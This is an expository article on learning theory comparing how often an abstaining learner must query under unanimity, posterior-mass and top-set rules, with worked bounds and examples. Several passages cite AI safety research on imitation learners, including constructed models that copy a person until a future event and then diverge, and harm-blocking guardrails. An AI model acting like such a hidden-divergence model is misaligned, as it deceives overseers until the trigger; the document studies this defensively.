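# How often a cautious learner must ask for help: unanimous agreement compared with posterior thresholds

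## The learner, the two kinds of rule and what is counted

Most learning algorithms must produce an answer for every input. A learner that can abstain may instead reply "I don't know" and receive the correct answer from a person or another trusted source. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) compares this learner to a general practitioner with a puzzling patient, who can risk a wrong diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money. Under a very cautious rule, the learner asks for help whenever the explanations that still fit the data disagree about the answer. More permissive rules let it disregard explanations it considers improbable. The rules differ in how many requests for help they can require, and the size of the difference depends on assumptions about mistakes, feedback, noise and the learner's initial beliefs.

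### The protocol

Learning proceeds in rounds. In each round, the learner receives an input it did not choose and either answers or declines. If it declines, it sees the correct answer or, when the task is to imitate a person (the demonstrator), observes that person take the action. A round in which the learner declines is called a query, or abstention. A round in which it answers incorrectly is called a mistake.

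Models differ in what the learner sees after it answers without asking for help. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the model now known by the initials of its title, KWIK. Every answer must be correct, or accurate to within a set tolerance. One bad answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay within a small limit fixed in advance. The learner sees the true output only after saying "I don't know", and the model counts these replies. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, permits a fixed number of mistakes and reveals the correct answer after every round. As Balsubramani notes, the two feedback conventions are equivalent as long as the learner never errs, because revealing the answer then only confirms what the learner already knew. They differ once mistakes are possible, since a learner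 that gets no feedback on its own answers can repeat an error indefinitely without finding out. Both papers let an adversary pick the inputs.

### Hypotheses, prior and posterior

A hypothesis is a rule that assigns an answer, or a probability for each possible answer, to every input. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses that the learner considers. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular patrons, one of whom is an instigator and another a peacemaker. A fight breaks out when the instigator is present and the peacemaker is not. The learner must predict whether a given group will fight, and the class contains one hypothesis for each way of assigning the two roles, or n(n − 1) in all.

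Three patrons, A, B and C, give six hypotheses. Suppose A and B come in together, without C, and a fight breaks out. C must then be the peacemaker, and the instigator is either A or B. These two remaining hypotheses form the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with every answer seen so far. They give different predictions for an evening when A drinks alone, but both predict no fight when B and C come in, because C would keep the peace whoever the instigator is. The learner can therefore be sure of some answers before it has identified the true hypothesis.

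The learner can be sure only if the true hypothesis is in the class to begin with, an assumption called realizability. If fights in this bar depended on the football results, which none of the six hypotheses include, the learner might eventually rule out all six, or the remaining hypotheses might agree on something false.

A Bayesian learner also gives each hypothesis a prior weight, with the weights summing to one. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For such a learner, realizability means that w is greater than zero. The posterior weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to the answers seen so far. If hypotheses give definite answers and the feedback contains no errors, that probability is always one or zero, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled to sum to one. The weight of the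 true hypothesis then never falls. For example, if w is 0.1 and the data refute hypotheses holding half of the prior weight, the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.2. Random answers are harder to learn from because a hypothesis that made the observed action unlikely loses weight but remains possible, so the learner can no longer rely on eliminating hypotheses.

### Why an imitator of people should ask

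Much of the recent interest in these rules comes from work on AI systems that learn to imitate people. In *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) argued that a predictor of human answers should either be reliable or indicate when it may not be, because in some settings a single wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an imitator in an environment that never restarts, where one wrong action may change everything that follows.

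Several hypotheses can fit all the training data and still differ later. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how to construct them. For any model of the person, there is a second model that copies it until some event that has not happened yet, then behaves differently. If the hypotheses are computer programs, and each additional bit of length halves the prior weight, the second program loses weight only for the extra code that describes the event and the new behaviour. Twenty extra bits would reduce its weight by a factor of about a million. No amount of data from before the event changes the ratio of the two programs' weights, because their predictions are identical until then. An imitator that acts on the weighted average of its hypotheses will therefore give some probability to actions that the person would never take.

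The 2024 paper recommends the 2021 imitator as a remedy, but only in theory, because computing it exactly is intractable and the tools to test an approximation do not yet exist. A forum post that announced the 2021 paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, says the imitator should ask for help when plausible models disagree. Two further quantities that matter for counting queries appear in the discussion below the post: δ, a known lower bound on w, and ε, an upper bound on the total prior weight of harmful hypotheses.

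### Three rules for when to query

Under the *unanimity rule*, the learner answers only if every hypothesis in the version space gives the same answer, and otherwise queries. Li and colleagues call this the enumeration algorithm; the name "unanimity principle" comes from *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016). Given realizability and error-free feedback, every answer is correct, because the true hypothesis is one of those that agree. Khani and colleagues also observe that no other rule with this guarantee can answer more often. If two consistent hypotheses disagree, either might be true, so any guess might be wrong. The rule does not use prior weights, so a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion can force a query as easily as one with a weight of 0.9.

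Under the *mass-threshold rule*, the learner gives an answer if hypotheses holding at least 1 − β of the posterior agree on it, and otherwise queries. β is the share of dissent the learner tolerates, and at β = 0 the rule reduces to unanimity. Sayedi and colleagues use a rule of this form for linear separators, which classify points by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. Their learner answers when the dissenting separators make up at most a fraction 1/C of the volume of all separators still consistent with the data. Under a uniform prior, this fraction is the posterior weight of the dissenting separators, so β equals 1/C.

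The *top-set rule* is the one in the 2021 imitation paper. The learner ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, heaviest first, and keeps the one at rank n if

weight(n) ≥ α × [weight(1) + weight(2) + … + weight(n)].

Going down the ranking, the weights never increase while their running total grows, so the condition cuts the list at a single point. The hypotheses above the cut are the top set. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, this set is finite and has at least one member, even when the class is infinite. If its members give definite answers, the learner answers when they all agree and queries otherwise. If they give probabilities, the learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, and queries with the remaining probability. For example, if one member gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.5 to each, the minima are 0.5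 and 0.3, so the learner queries with probability 0.2.

α and β are both commonly called posterior thresholds, which invites confusion. β is a threshold on the combined weight behind an answer, while α determines which hypotheses enter the top set, all of which must agree before the learner answers. Neither rule is always more cautious. Suppose β = 0.05 and α = 0.03, and two hypotheses that disagree hold 0.96 and 0.04 of the posterior. The mass-threshold learner answers, but the top-set learner queries because its top set includes both hypotheses. Now suppose one hypothesis holds 0.80 and twenty that disagree with it hold 0.01 each. The mass-threshold learner queries because a fifth of the posterior is on hypotheses that disagree with the first, but the top-set learner answers. Even the first of the twenty has only about 0.012 of the running total, which is below α, so the top set excludes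 them all.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested both kinds of threshold in a simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown payoffs, and a payoff that was too high caused an "explosion" that ended the episode. One guardrail blocked an option when the probability of an explosion, averaged over the posterior, exceeded a limit. (If every hypothesis predicted harm or safety with certainty, this average would be the posterior mass of the hypotheses that predict harm, and the guardrail would be a mass threshold.) Another blocked an option when any hypothesis in the top set gave a probability above the limit. With α near 0, the top-set guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it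 behaved more like the averaging guardrail. The simulation used only 1,024 hypotheses and blocked actions did not lead to queries, so the result illustrates how α affects caution but provides little evidence about the number of queries.

### Four hypotheses and one dissenter

Suppose that four hypotheses remain and that only the lightest dissents on the current input.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | Answer |
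|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.000 | yes |
| h₂ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.053 | yes |
| h₃ | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.031 | yes |
| h₄ | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 | no |

Under unanimity the learner queries, because h₄ is still consistent with the data and disagrees with the other three hypotheses. Under the mass-threshold rule with β = 0.05 it answers "yes", because hypotheses with 0.98 of the posterior mass agree on that answer and the rule requires 0.95. Under the top-set rule the result depends on α. At α = 0.01 all four hypotheses pass the test in the fourth column, so the learner queries. At α = 0.03 h₄ fails the test and the other three agree, so the learner answers "yes".

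If h₄ is the true hypothesis, the learners that answered are wrong. The learners that queried see "no", discard the other three hypotheses and never need to ask again. If learners receive the correct answer after every round, the mistaken ones are also left with h₄ alone after this one mistake. If they receive it only after queries, the mistaken learners' weights don't change, and they will answer "yes" each time the same input returns. Bengio and colleagues describe the same danger in a committee where one unidentified member holds the correct theory. A majority vote gives no protection when that member is in the minority.

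If h₁ is true, the queries achieved very little. They removed a hypothesis with 2 per cent of the posterior, which raises the weight of h₁ from 0.90 to about 0.92. Someone who trusts these weights would expect "yes" to be wrong one time in fifty, which may be acceptable for a film recommendation but not for a drug dose. That estimate assumes the weights are accurate. The 2021 paper advises setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, so that the true hypothesis very probably keeps its vote, but concedes that w is unknown in practice and has to be estimated.

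### What a bound may count

In the KWIK model, a bound is the largest number of queries that any sequence of inputs and any true hypothesis in the class can force. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the smallest worst-case number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee if it never abstains. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, limit mistakes separately and then bound the number of "nontrivial rounds", in which the learner either errs or abstains. These totals include mistakes, so reading them as query counts overstates the queries whenever the learner errs.

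If the demonstrator's actions or the learner's own choices are random, a bound may instead apply to the expected number of queries. This equals the expected sum of the probabilities of querying in each round. Even if the expected number is low, an occasional run may need a great many queries.

In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues bound a weaker quantity, the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities. Cubing makes small probabilities much smaller, so a thousand rounds with a query probability of 0.1 produce a hundred queries on average but add only 1 to the sum. If the learner queries in round t with probability 1/√t, the cubes add up to about 2.6 over infinitely many rounds, while the expected number of queries reaches about 2,000 after a million rounds and grows without limit. A finite sum of cubes guarantees that the query probability tends to zero, but as Cohen and colleagues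 acknowledge, it leaves open whether the total number of queries is finite.

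## Unanimity: each query removes at least one hypothesis

When the answers contain no errors and the true hypothesis is in the class H, the unanimity rule never makes a mistake and queries at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in H. Some classes require that many queries, but others, including some with infinitely many hypotheses, require only a few, so the size of a class is often a poor guide to how many queries the learner will need.

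### The enumeration algorithm

Li and colleagues carry out the rule with a procedure that keeps track of the version space V:

1. Before the first round, put every hypothesis in H into V.
2. When an input x arrives, work out the answer that each hypothesis in V gives for x.
3. If V is empty, report that the true hypothesis was never in the class.
4. If all the hypotheses in V give the same answer, give that answer.
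5. If they give two or more different answers, query. Then remove from V every hypothesis whose answer for x differs from the correct one.

The true hypothesis always gives the correct answer, so it stays in V and the learner's unanimous answers are correct. Whenever the learner queries, the hypotheses in V give at least two different answers and only one can be correct, so step 5 removes at least one hypothesis. V starts with |H| members and always keeps at least one, which gives the bound of |H| − 1 queries. Rounds in which the learner answers do not change V, so there can be any number of them.

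The number of possible inputs also limits the number of queries. After a query on x, every hypothesis left in V gives the correct answer for x, so the learner never asks about the same input twice. Li and colleagues describe a "memorization algorithm" that relies only on this fact, storing each answer it receives and querying on every new input. The unanimity learner makes at most |H| − 1 queries or one query per possible input, whichever is smaller.

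Even this smaller number can be too high. The bar with three patrons has six hypotheses and eight possible groups of customers, so the bound is five queries, but the worst case is four. At the start, any group about which the hypotheses disagree would fight under exactly two of the six. The first query therefore leaves at most four hypotheses, and at most three more queries can follow. Four queries occur if C is the instigator, B is the peacemaker, and the customers on four quiet evenings are A alone, then A and B, then B alone, then B and C. The first evening rules out A as the instigator, which removes two hypotheses, and each later evening removes one more.

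### Classes that need every query

Suppose there are n points and n hypotheses, and each hypothesis gives "positive" at its own point and "negative" everywhere else. Suppose also that the learner sees the truly positive point last. At each earlier point, one surviving hypothesis gives "positive" and the rest give "negative", so the learner queries, sees "negative" and removes one hypothesis. It makes n − 1 queries, which equals the bound, and reordering those n − 1 points would not reduce the number.

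Balsubramani describes this class for inputs that are strings of bits. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible strings, one of which is positive. A learner that is not allowed to make mistakes can need 1,048,575 queries to find it, while a learner that always guessed "negative" would be wrong only once.

The same pattern can occur inside classes that look more ordinary. A conjunction is a rule that gives "positive" when all the variables on some list are true. Li and colleagues state that a learner of conjunctions over n true-or-false variables may need a number of queries that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2). One way to see why is to arrange the variables in pairs and consider only the 2^(n/2) conjunctions that list one variable from each pair. An input in which only one conjunction's listed variables are true satisfies that conjunction and no other in this group, because every other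 one requires at least one variable that is false. On these inputs, the conjunctions behave like the single-point hypotheses. With forty variables, the learner may need more than a million queries.

Research on learners that answer only when they are certain is older than the KWIK model. Rivest and Sloan wrote about reliable learning in 1988, and Kivinen later published negative results on it.

Thresholds on a line also reach the bound, but for a different reason. Let hypothesis hᵢ label every input up to i "positive" and every later input "negative", for i = 1, 2, …, n. If hₙ is true and the inputs arrive in the order 2, 3, 4, …, n, every correct answer is "positive". The answer at 2 removes only h₁, the answer at 3 removes only h₂, and so on, for n − 1 queries in total.

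The number of queries here depends heavily on the order of the inputs. If each input fell in the middle of the range still in doubt, each answer would remove about half of the remaining thresholds. With 1,024 thresholds, the learner would need ten queries to find the right one, compared with 1,023 in the worst order. In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to ask about, so it would use the faster order. Balsubramani points out that researchers in that field arrived at the enumeration algorithm independently. But a learner that has to deal with inputs as they arrive can't choose their order, so a worst-case bound has to allow for the slowest one.

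### Large classes that need few queries

Now let H contain every way of labelling d points "positive" or "negative". There are 2^d hypotheses, so the enumeration bound is 2^d − 1 queries. But the learner asks about each point at most once, so it never needs more than d queries. It may need all d, because the labels of some points don't constrain the labels of the others. The worst case is therefore d queries, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

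With 20 points, the learner makes 20 queries, one for every input, so it memorises the answers and never answers a new input by itself. Twenty queries is few only compared with the more than one million hypotheses in the class.

Parity functions are a better example, because the learner can work out most of the answers. The inputs are strings of d bits. Each hypothesis is defined by a set of positions and outputs 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. There are again 2^d hypotheses, but now there are also 2^d inputs.

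Suppose d = 3 and the learner has asked about 110 and 011, and the answers were 1 and 0. Adding the two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 101. Parities add in the same way, so the answer for 101 must be 1 + 0 = 1, and the learner can give it without asking. In general, the learner knows the answer for any string that is a sum of strings it has asked about. For any other string, exactly half of the surviving hypotheses give 1 and half give 0, so a query removes half of them whatever the answer is. After d queries, only one hypothesis is left. With 20 bits, the learner needs at most 20 queries to answer all 1,048,576 inputs, whatever order they come in.

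Linear functions work similarly, but the class is infinite. Li and colleagues illustrate them with a traveller who must learn the costs of the roads in a network. Each road has a list of three known numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of those numbers with fixed but unknown weights. Suppose the traveller has found that a road with the list [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Subtracting the second from the first shows that a road with [0, 1, 1] must cost 2. The cost of a road with [0, 0, 1] is still unknown, because no combination of the first two lists produces that one. Once the traveller learns that it costs 0, the weights must be 1, 2 and 0, which gives the cost of every road.

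With d weights, the learner queries only when the new list is not a combination of earlier ones, which can happen at most d times. This limit holds even with infinitely many possible weightings, because a single exact number rules out infinitely many of them at once. Guessing from the same data would be riskier, because weights of 1, 1 and 1 also fit the first two roads but give [0, 0, 1] a cost of 1 when its true cost is 0.

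Li and colleagues give another infinite class, in which the answer is the distance from the input to an unknown point in the plane. One answer narrows the unknown point to a circle around the input. A second usually leaves two candidates, mirror images across the line through the two inputs. The learner can answer for any further input on that line, since both candidates are equally far from it. An input off the line requires a third query, which settles the location.

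The number of queries also stays small when the learner does not know which of several classes contains the true hypothesis. Li and colleagues run one learner for each class and query whenever any remaining learner would query or two of them disagree. Each disagreement eliminates at least one learner, so k classes add at most k − 1 queries to the total that the separate learners need. In their example, the answer is either the input's distance from an unknown point on a line or a straight-line function of the input. Once the learners know that inputs 2 and 8 have answers 2 and 4, both are certain about input 1, but the distance learner predicts 3 and the straight-line learner predicts 5/3. A third query gives 3 and eliminates the straight-line class.

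Storing every hypothesis in the version space can take an exponential amount of memory, as Balsubramani notes. The parity and linear learners avoid this because they need to store only the examples they have asked about, of which there are at most d. They can use linear algebra to check whether the answer to a new input follows from those examples.

### Why the count cannot fall below the logarithm

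Hanneke (2024) proves in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* that, for any class H with a fixed number of possible answers, the worst-case number of queries is at least logarithmic in |H|. If each input has k possible answers, at least 1/k of the surviving hypotheses must agree on one of them. An adversary who always reveals the most common answer leaves at least |H|/k hypotheses after one query, |H|/k² after two, and so on. As long as two or more remain, they disagree on some input, which the adversary can use to force another query. The worst case is therefore at least log_k |H| queries.

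Together with the enumeration bound, this gives

log_k |H| ≤ worst-case number of queries ≤ |H| − 1.

Hanneke also shows that neither end of the range can be improved without knowing more about the class. For any size n that is a power of k, there is a class of n hypotheses at each end. With yes-or-no answers and 1,024 hypotheses, the worst case may be anywhere from 10 to 1,023 queries, depending on how the hypotheses differ.

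### The exact count

Li and colleagues left open whether some "dimension" of a class could determine its KWIK bound. Zhang and Chaudhuri's extended Littlestone dimension does this for yes-or-no answers without noise, when the number of permitted mistakes is set to zero. The dimension counts rounds in which the learner either errs or queries, so when no mistakes are allowed, it counts only queries.

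The dimension is defined using a tree that represents the adversary's plan. Each branching point holds an input. Two solid branches, one for each answer, show what happens if the learner guesses wrongly and the adversary reveals that answer. A single dashed branch shows which answer the adversary reveals if the learner queries. Every path ends at a hypothesis that fits all the answers along the way, so the adversary's answers always satisfy the realizability assumption. If the learner is allowed no mistakes, only the path made only of dashed branches matters. The dimension at zero mistakes is the length of the longest such path in any tree.

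Zhang and Chaudhuri draw a tree for four thresholds, h₁ to h₄, as defined above. Its dashed path forces three queries:

| Input | Hypotheses giving "negative" | Hypotheses giving "positive" | Answer revealed after a query | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | h₁ | h₂, h₃, h₄ | positive | h₂, h₃, h₄ |
| 3 | h₂ | h₃, h₄ | positive | h₃, h₄ |
| 4 | h₃ | h₄ | positive | h₄ |

If the learner guesses at any of these inputs, the adversary can contradict the guess and still leave a threshold that fits. A learner that must avoid all mistakes therefore has to query three times.

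For a finite class, the count can also be worked out one step at a time. Let Q(V) be the largest number of queries that an adversary can force when V is the version space. If V has one member, Q(V) is 0. Otherwise,

Q(V) = 1 + max over x, max over y, of Q(V after answer y to input x),

where x ranges over the inputs on which V disagrees. The ordinary Littlestone dimension, L(V), which counts the mistakes of a learner that never abstains, follows almost the same formula:

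L(V) = 1 + max over x, min over y, of L(V after answer y to input x).

The change from "max" to "min" comes from the learner's guess. A learner that has to guess can choose the answer that would leave the harder problem, so a wrong guess leaves the easier one. If the learner queries without guessing, the adversary can reveal whichever answer leaves the harder problem.

With thresholds, an adversary can force more queries than mistakes. An input splits n thresholds into two groups. To prolong the querying, the adversary splits off one threshold at a time and keeps the larger group, which gives n − 1 queries. To force mistakes, it must split the thresholds as evenly as possible, since only the smaller group counts, so it can force only about log₂ n mistakes. Four thresholds allow three queries and two mistakes. With parity functions, every disputed input splits the hypotheses into equal and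 equally difficult halves, so "max" and "min" give the same result and both counts equal d.

Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no deterministic learner with the same guarantee has a smaller worst case. When no mistakes are allowed, their optimal algorithm answers if all hypotheses in the version space agree and otherwise abstains, so it is the enumeration algorithm.

### The eluder dimension

The same number appears elsewhere in learning theory as the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced to analyse learners that choose actions and learn from the results. In the version for definite answers that Hanneke uses, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs, answered by one hypothesis in the class, where for each input some other hypothesis matches all the earlier answers but gives a different answer to that input.

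A unanimity learner queries on exactly those inputs. The queries from any run, listed with their answers, form such a sequence. Conversely, if the hypothesis behind the answers in such a sequence is the true one, the learner must query on every input in the sequence. The eluder dimension therefore equals the worst-case number of queries under unanimity, and for yes-or-no answers it also equals the extended Littlestone dimension at zero mistakes.

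Hanneke also proves that, for a given true hypothesis, the eluder dimension is the length of the longest chain of version spaces in which each is strictly smaller than the one before. Chains are short for parity functions because every step removes half of the remaining hypotheses, but they can be long for the single-point class because each step can remove just one.

Russo and Van Roy's original definition can give a larger number, because it requires only two hypotheses that agree with each other on the earlier inputs and disagree on the current one, even if neither fits the true answers. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that this version can be as high as |H|(|H| − 1)/2. (This Li is not the Li of the KWIK paper.) They use the version centred on one fixed hypothesis. That version is also the right one for counting queries, because the learner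 sees the true answers and discards every hypothesis that conflicts with them.

### What makes a long sequence of queries possible

The single-point class and the thresholds both force n − 1 queries, but two further measures distinguish how they do so. One is the star number. Take a central hypothesis and a set of inputs such that, for each input in the set, the class contains a hypothesis that disagrees with the central one on that input and on no other input in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. If the central hypothesis is true, knowing the answers to all the other inputs in the set still doesn't settle the remaining one, so the learner must query every input in the set, whatever order they come in.

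The other is the threshold dimension, which measures how long a staircase the class contains. On a staircase of inputs, each dissenting hypothesis agrees with the true one up to some point and disagrees from there on. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates how closely the definitions match. For each position in a sequence of inputs, all three require a hypothesis that agrees with the central one at every earlier position and disagrees at that position. They differ only in what happens later:

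| Measure | At later positions, the dissenting hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Eluder dimension | may agree or disagree |
| Star number | must agree |
| Threshold dimension | must disagree |

The eluder dimension has the weakest requirement, so it is at least as large as the other two. Li, Foster and colleagues prove an upper bound, which Hanneke states as 4 raised to the larger of the star number and the threshold dimension. If a class can force 4¹⁰ queries, or about a million, it must therefore contain a star or a staircase of at least ten inputs. Li, Foster and colleagues also show that both the lower and the upper bound can be tight, so the gap can be exponential, and a class with only small stars and short staircases can still force many queries.

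The star number also measures how much a learner would gain by choosing its own questions. For thresholds it is only 2. If the true threshold is h₅, the answers at 5 and 6 are enough to identify it. Hanneke reports that the star number and the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's complexity, together determine how many labels an active learner needs. A small star number does not guarantee few queries when the learner cannot choose its inputs, as the thresholds in their worst order show.

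A small Littlestone dimension does not protect the learner either. For the single-point class it is 1, because a learner willing to guess makes only one mistake, but the number of queries grows with the class. The measures compare as follows, with n at least 3:

| Class | Hypotheses | Worst-case queries | Star number | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n single-point functions | n | n − 1 | n − 1 | 1 |
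| n thresholds | n | n − 1 | 2 | log₂ n, rounded down |
| All labelings of d points | 2^d | d | d | d |
| Parity functions on d bits | 2^d | d | d | d |
| Linear functions of d variables | infinite | d | d | d |
| Single-point functions on infinitely many points | infinite | unlimited | infinite | 1 |
| Thresholds on a continuous interval | infinite | unlimited | 2 | infinite |

Hanneke proves that for any class H with yes-or-no answers, the star number multiplied by the Littlestone dimension is at least log₂ |H|. This is why at least one of the last two columns is always large when such a class is large. If the class is infinite, at least one of the two measures is infinite.

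### Infinite classes

Suppose the threshold t can be any number between 0 and 1, and inputs up to t are positive. Let the true threshold be 1/2 and the inputs be 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, 15/32 and so on, each halfway between the previous input and 1/2. Every input is positive. But at each step, a threshold between the previous input and the current one would fit all the earlier answers and make the current input negative, so the learner has to query. The inputs never reach 1/2, so this continues indefinitely.

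Storing the threshold with finite precision makes the bound finite but too large to be useful. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, and inputs in the worst order could force nearly that many queries. Allowing a few mistakes would not help in the continuous case, since Zhang and Chaudhuri point out that the number of abstentions is unlimited for any finite number of mistakes.

The number of queries can be finite in every run yet have no upper bound across runs. If the thresholds are the positive whole numbers, the learner eventually stops querying, whatever the true threshold is. Until it sees its first "negative", it can query only on inputs at or below the true threshold, and afterwards only finitely many thresholds remain. But an adversary can make the first input arbitrarily large and then work downwards one number at a time, so the number of queries can exceed any limit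 set in advance.

Hanneke shows that every infinite class has an infinite eluder sequence if each input has only finitely many possible answers. For yes-or-no questions, unanimity therefore has a finite worst-case bound exactly when the class is finite. The linear and distance functions are exceptions only because a single input can have infinitely many answers. Hanneke gives a simpler example in which each hypothesis answers every input with its own fixed whole number, so one answer identifies the true hypothesis even though there are infinitely many.

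This is a problem for an imitator whose hypotheses are computer programs. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed how to take any model of a person and build another that copies it until some future event. A similar construction gives, for every situation, a program that copies the person everywhere except there. If the person's behaviour is deterministic and the class includes all these programs, they form a star around the true model that covers every situation. However long the imitator has watched, each new situation still has one surviving program that predicts something different. A unanimity learner therefore has to ask about every new situation, even if these programs have very little prior weight.

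## Posterior mass: why the query count can be logarithmic in the prior weight

Under the mass-threshold rule, a dissenting program can trigger a query by itself only if it has more than a fraction β of the posterior mass. If the answers contain no errors and the learner sees the correct one after every round, the learner makes at most (1/β)·ln(1/w) queries, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis and ln is the natural logarithm. The number of hypotheses does not appear in this bound. In exchange, the learner may make mistakes, but the same argument also bounds their number.

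### One budget for queries and mistakes

The surviving mass is the total prior weight of the version space. It starts at 1 and falls as answers rule out hypotheses. Assume β is less than 1/2, so two answers cannot both have enough support.

When the learner queries, no answer has the support of 1 − β of the surviving mass, so the hypotheses that gave the correct answer, which are the ones that survive, hold less than 1 − β of the earlier mass. When the learner makes a mistake, hypotheses with at least 1 − β of the mass gave the wrong answer and are eliminated, which leaves at most β. When the learner answers correctly, hypotheses that disagreed may be eliminated, but the mass never increases.

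The true hypothesis always survives, so the mass can't fall below w. After Q queries and M mistakes, in any order,

w ≤ (1 − β)^Q × β^M.

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

Q·ln(1/(1 − β)) + M·ln(1/β) ≤ ln(1/w).

Each query uses up at least ln(1/(1 − β)) of the right-hand side, and each mistake uses up at least ln(1/β), so a run with many queries has room for few mistakes. Since ln(1/(1 − β)) is at least β, the number of queries is at most (1/β)·ln(1/w). This simpler bound is only slightly looser when β is small. At β = 0.05, ln(1/(1 − β)) is about 0.0513.

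Rounds in which the learner answers correctly don't count toward the limit on mistakes or the limit on queries, so there can be any number of them. The limit on mistakes depends on feedback after the learner's own answers, and the limit on queries depends on feedback after each query. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies the opposite arrangement, in which abstaining hides the answer, so a query would not remove any posterior mass.

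### What the prior weight contributes

Halving w adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the budget. At β = 0.05 this raises the limit by 13 or 14 queries, however small w was before.

The class can therefore be infinite, provided the true hypothesis has some weight. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) gives the example of an endless list in which the hypothesis at position i has weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the list contains the whole-number thresholds, for which requiring unanimity puts no upper bound on the number of queries across runs. If the true threshold is 1,000, its weight is about one in a million, and a learner with β = 0.05 makes at most 269 queries in any order of inputs. An adversary can't force a query by starting with a huge input, because the thresholds large enough to label it "positive" have almost no weight and the learner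 answers "negative".

For computer programs, a common choice is to give a program of b bits the weight 2^(−b), with a coding scheme that keeps the total at or below 1. Then ln(1/w) = b·ln 2. If the true model takes 100 bits, the budget is 69.3, which at β = 0.05 pays for at most 1,351 queries or 23 mistakes. There are about 10³⁰ strings of that length. (This assumes a person whose behaviour is deterministic.)

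The bound can also be useful when no single hypothesis has any weight, as under a uniform prior on a continuous range. The proof only requires a lower bound on the surviving mass, and every hypothesis that gives the right answers on the inputs of a particular run counts towards that mass. On the earlier sequence of inputs 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, 15/32, ..., where the true threshold is 1/2 and a learner that requires unanimity queries forever, a mass-threshold learner with a uniform prior and β = 0.05 queries four times. At the fifth input, 31/64, the dissenting thresholds hold about 3 per cent of the posterior. Their share roughly halves at each later input, so the learner answers "positive" from then on and is always right, and at least half of the prior survives throughout.

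That protection depends on the inputs. If they close in on 1/2 from both sides, the surviving mass shrinks towards zero and the number of queries has no limit. Sayedi and colleagues avoid this problem for linear separators by assuming that every input has length 1 and lies at least a distance γ, the margin, from the true boundary. Any separator whose d coordinates are all within γ/√d of the true ones then labels every input correctly. These separators fill a small cube inside the larger cube of all candidates, and comparing the volumes gives a budget of d·ln(1 + √d/γ). For ten coordinates and γ = 0.1, the budget is about 34.9, which allows up to 679 queries at β = 0.05.

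### What the threshold contributes

The limit on the number of queries includes a factor of 1/β, which can matter more than the logarithm of the prior weight w. Summaries that call the number of queries logarithmic in the prior weight often omit this factor. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the limit by about five. For a change in the prior weight to have the same effect, w would have to fall to its fifth power, for example from one in a thousand to one in 10¹⁵. If the learner rules out mistakes by setting β below w, 1/β is larger than 1/w.

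With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, each has weight 1/1,024, so the budget is ln 1,024, or about 6.93. The middle columns of the table give the most queries this budget allows if mistakes use none of it, and the most mistakes it allows if queries use none of it. For unanimity, the figures come from the enumeration bound, because a query there uses none of the budget in the formula. The last column gives the exact worst case for 1,024 thresholds on a line.

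| β | Queries, at most | Mistakes, at most | Queries that thresholds can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unanimity) | 1,023 | 0 | 1,023 |
| 0.01 | 689 | 1 | 292 |
| 0.05 | 135 | 2 | 87 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 5 | 20 |

At β = 0.05, each mistake lowers the maximum number of queries by about 58, so a learner can make at most 135 queries in a run with no mistakes, 76 with one mistake and 18 with two. At β = 0.01, each mistake lowers the maximum by about 458.

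For very small β, the formula gives a looser bound than enumeration does. At β = 0.005 it gives a limit of 1,382 queries, but the enumeration bound of 1,023 still applies.

### Sequences that use up the budget

To force as many queries as possible, an adversary sets up each round so that the hypotheses that disagree with the rest are wrong and hold slightly more than a fraction β of the surviving mass. The learner has to query, and the answer removes only those hypotheses.

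With β = 0.05 and w = 1/1,024, a class of 136 hypotheses is enough to reach the limit exactly. The first dissenter gets 5.005 per cent of the prior, the second gets 5.005 per cent of what remains, and so on for 135 dissenters. The true hypothesis gets the remainder, about 1/1,024. On the first input only the first dissenter disagrees with the rest, on the second input only the second does, and so on, so the learner queries 135 times.

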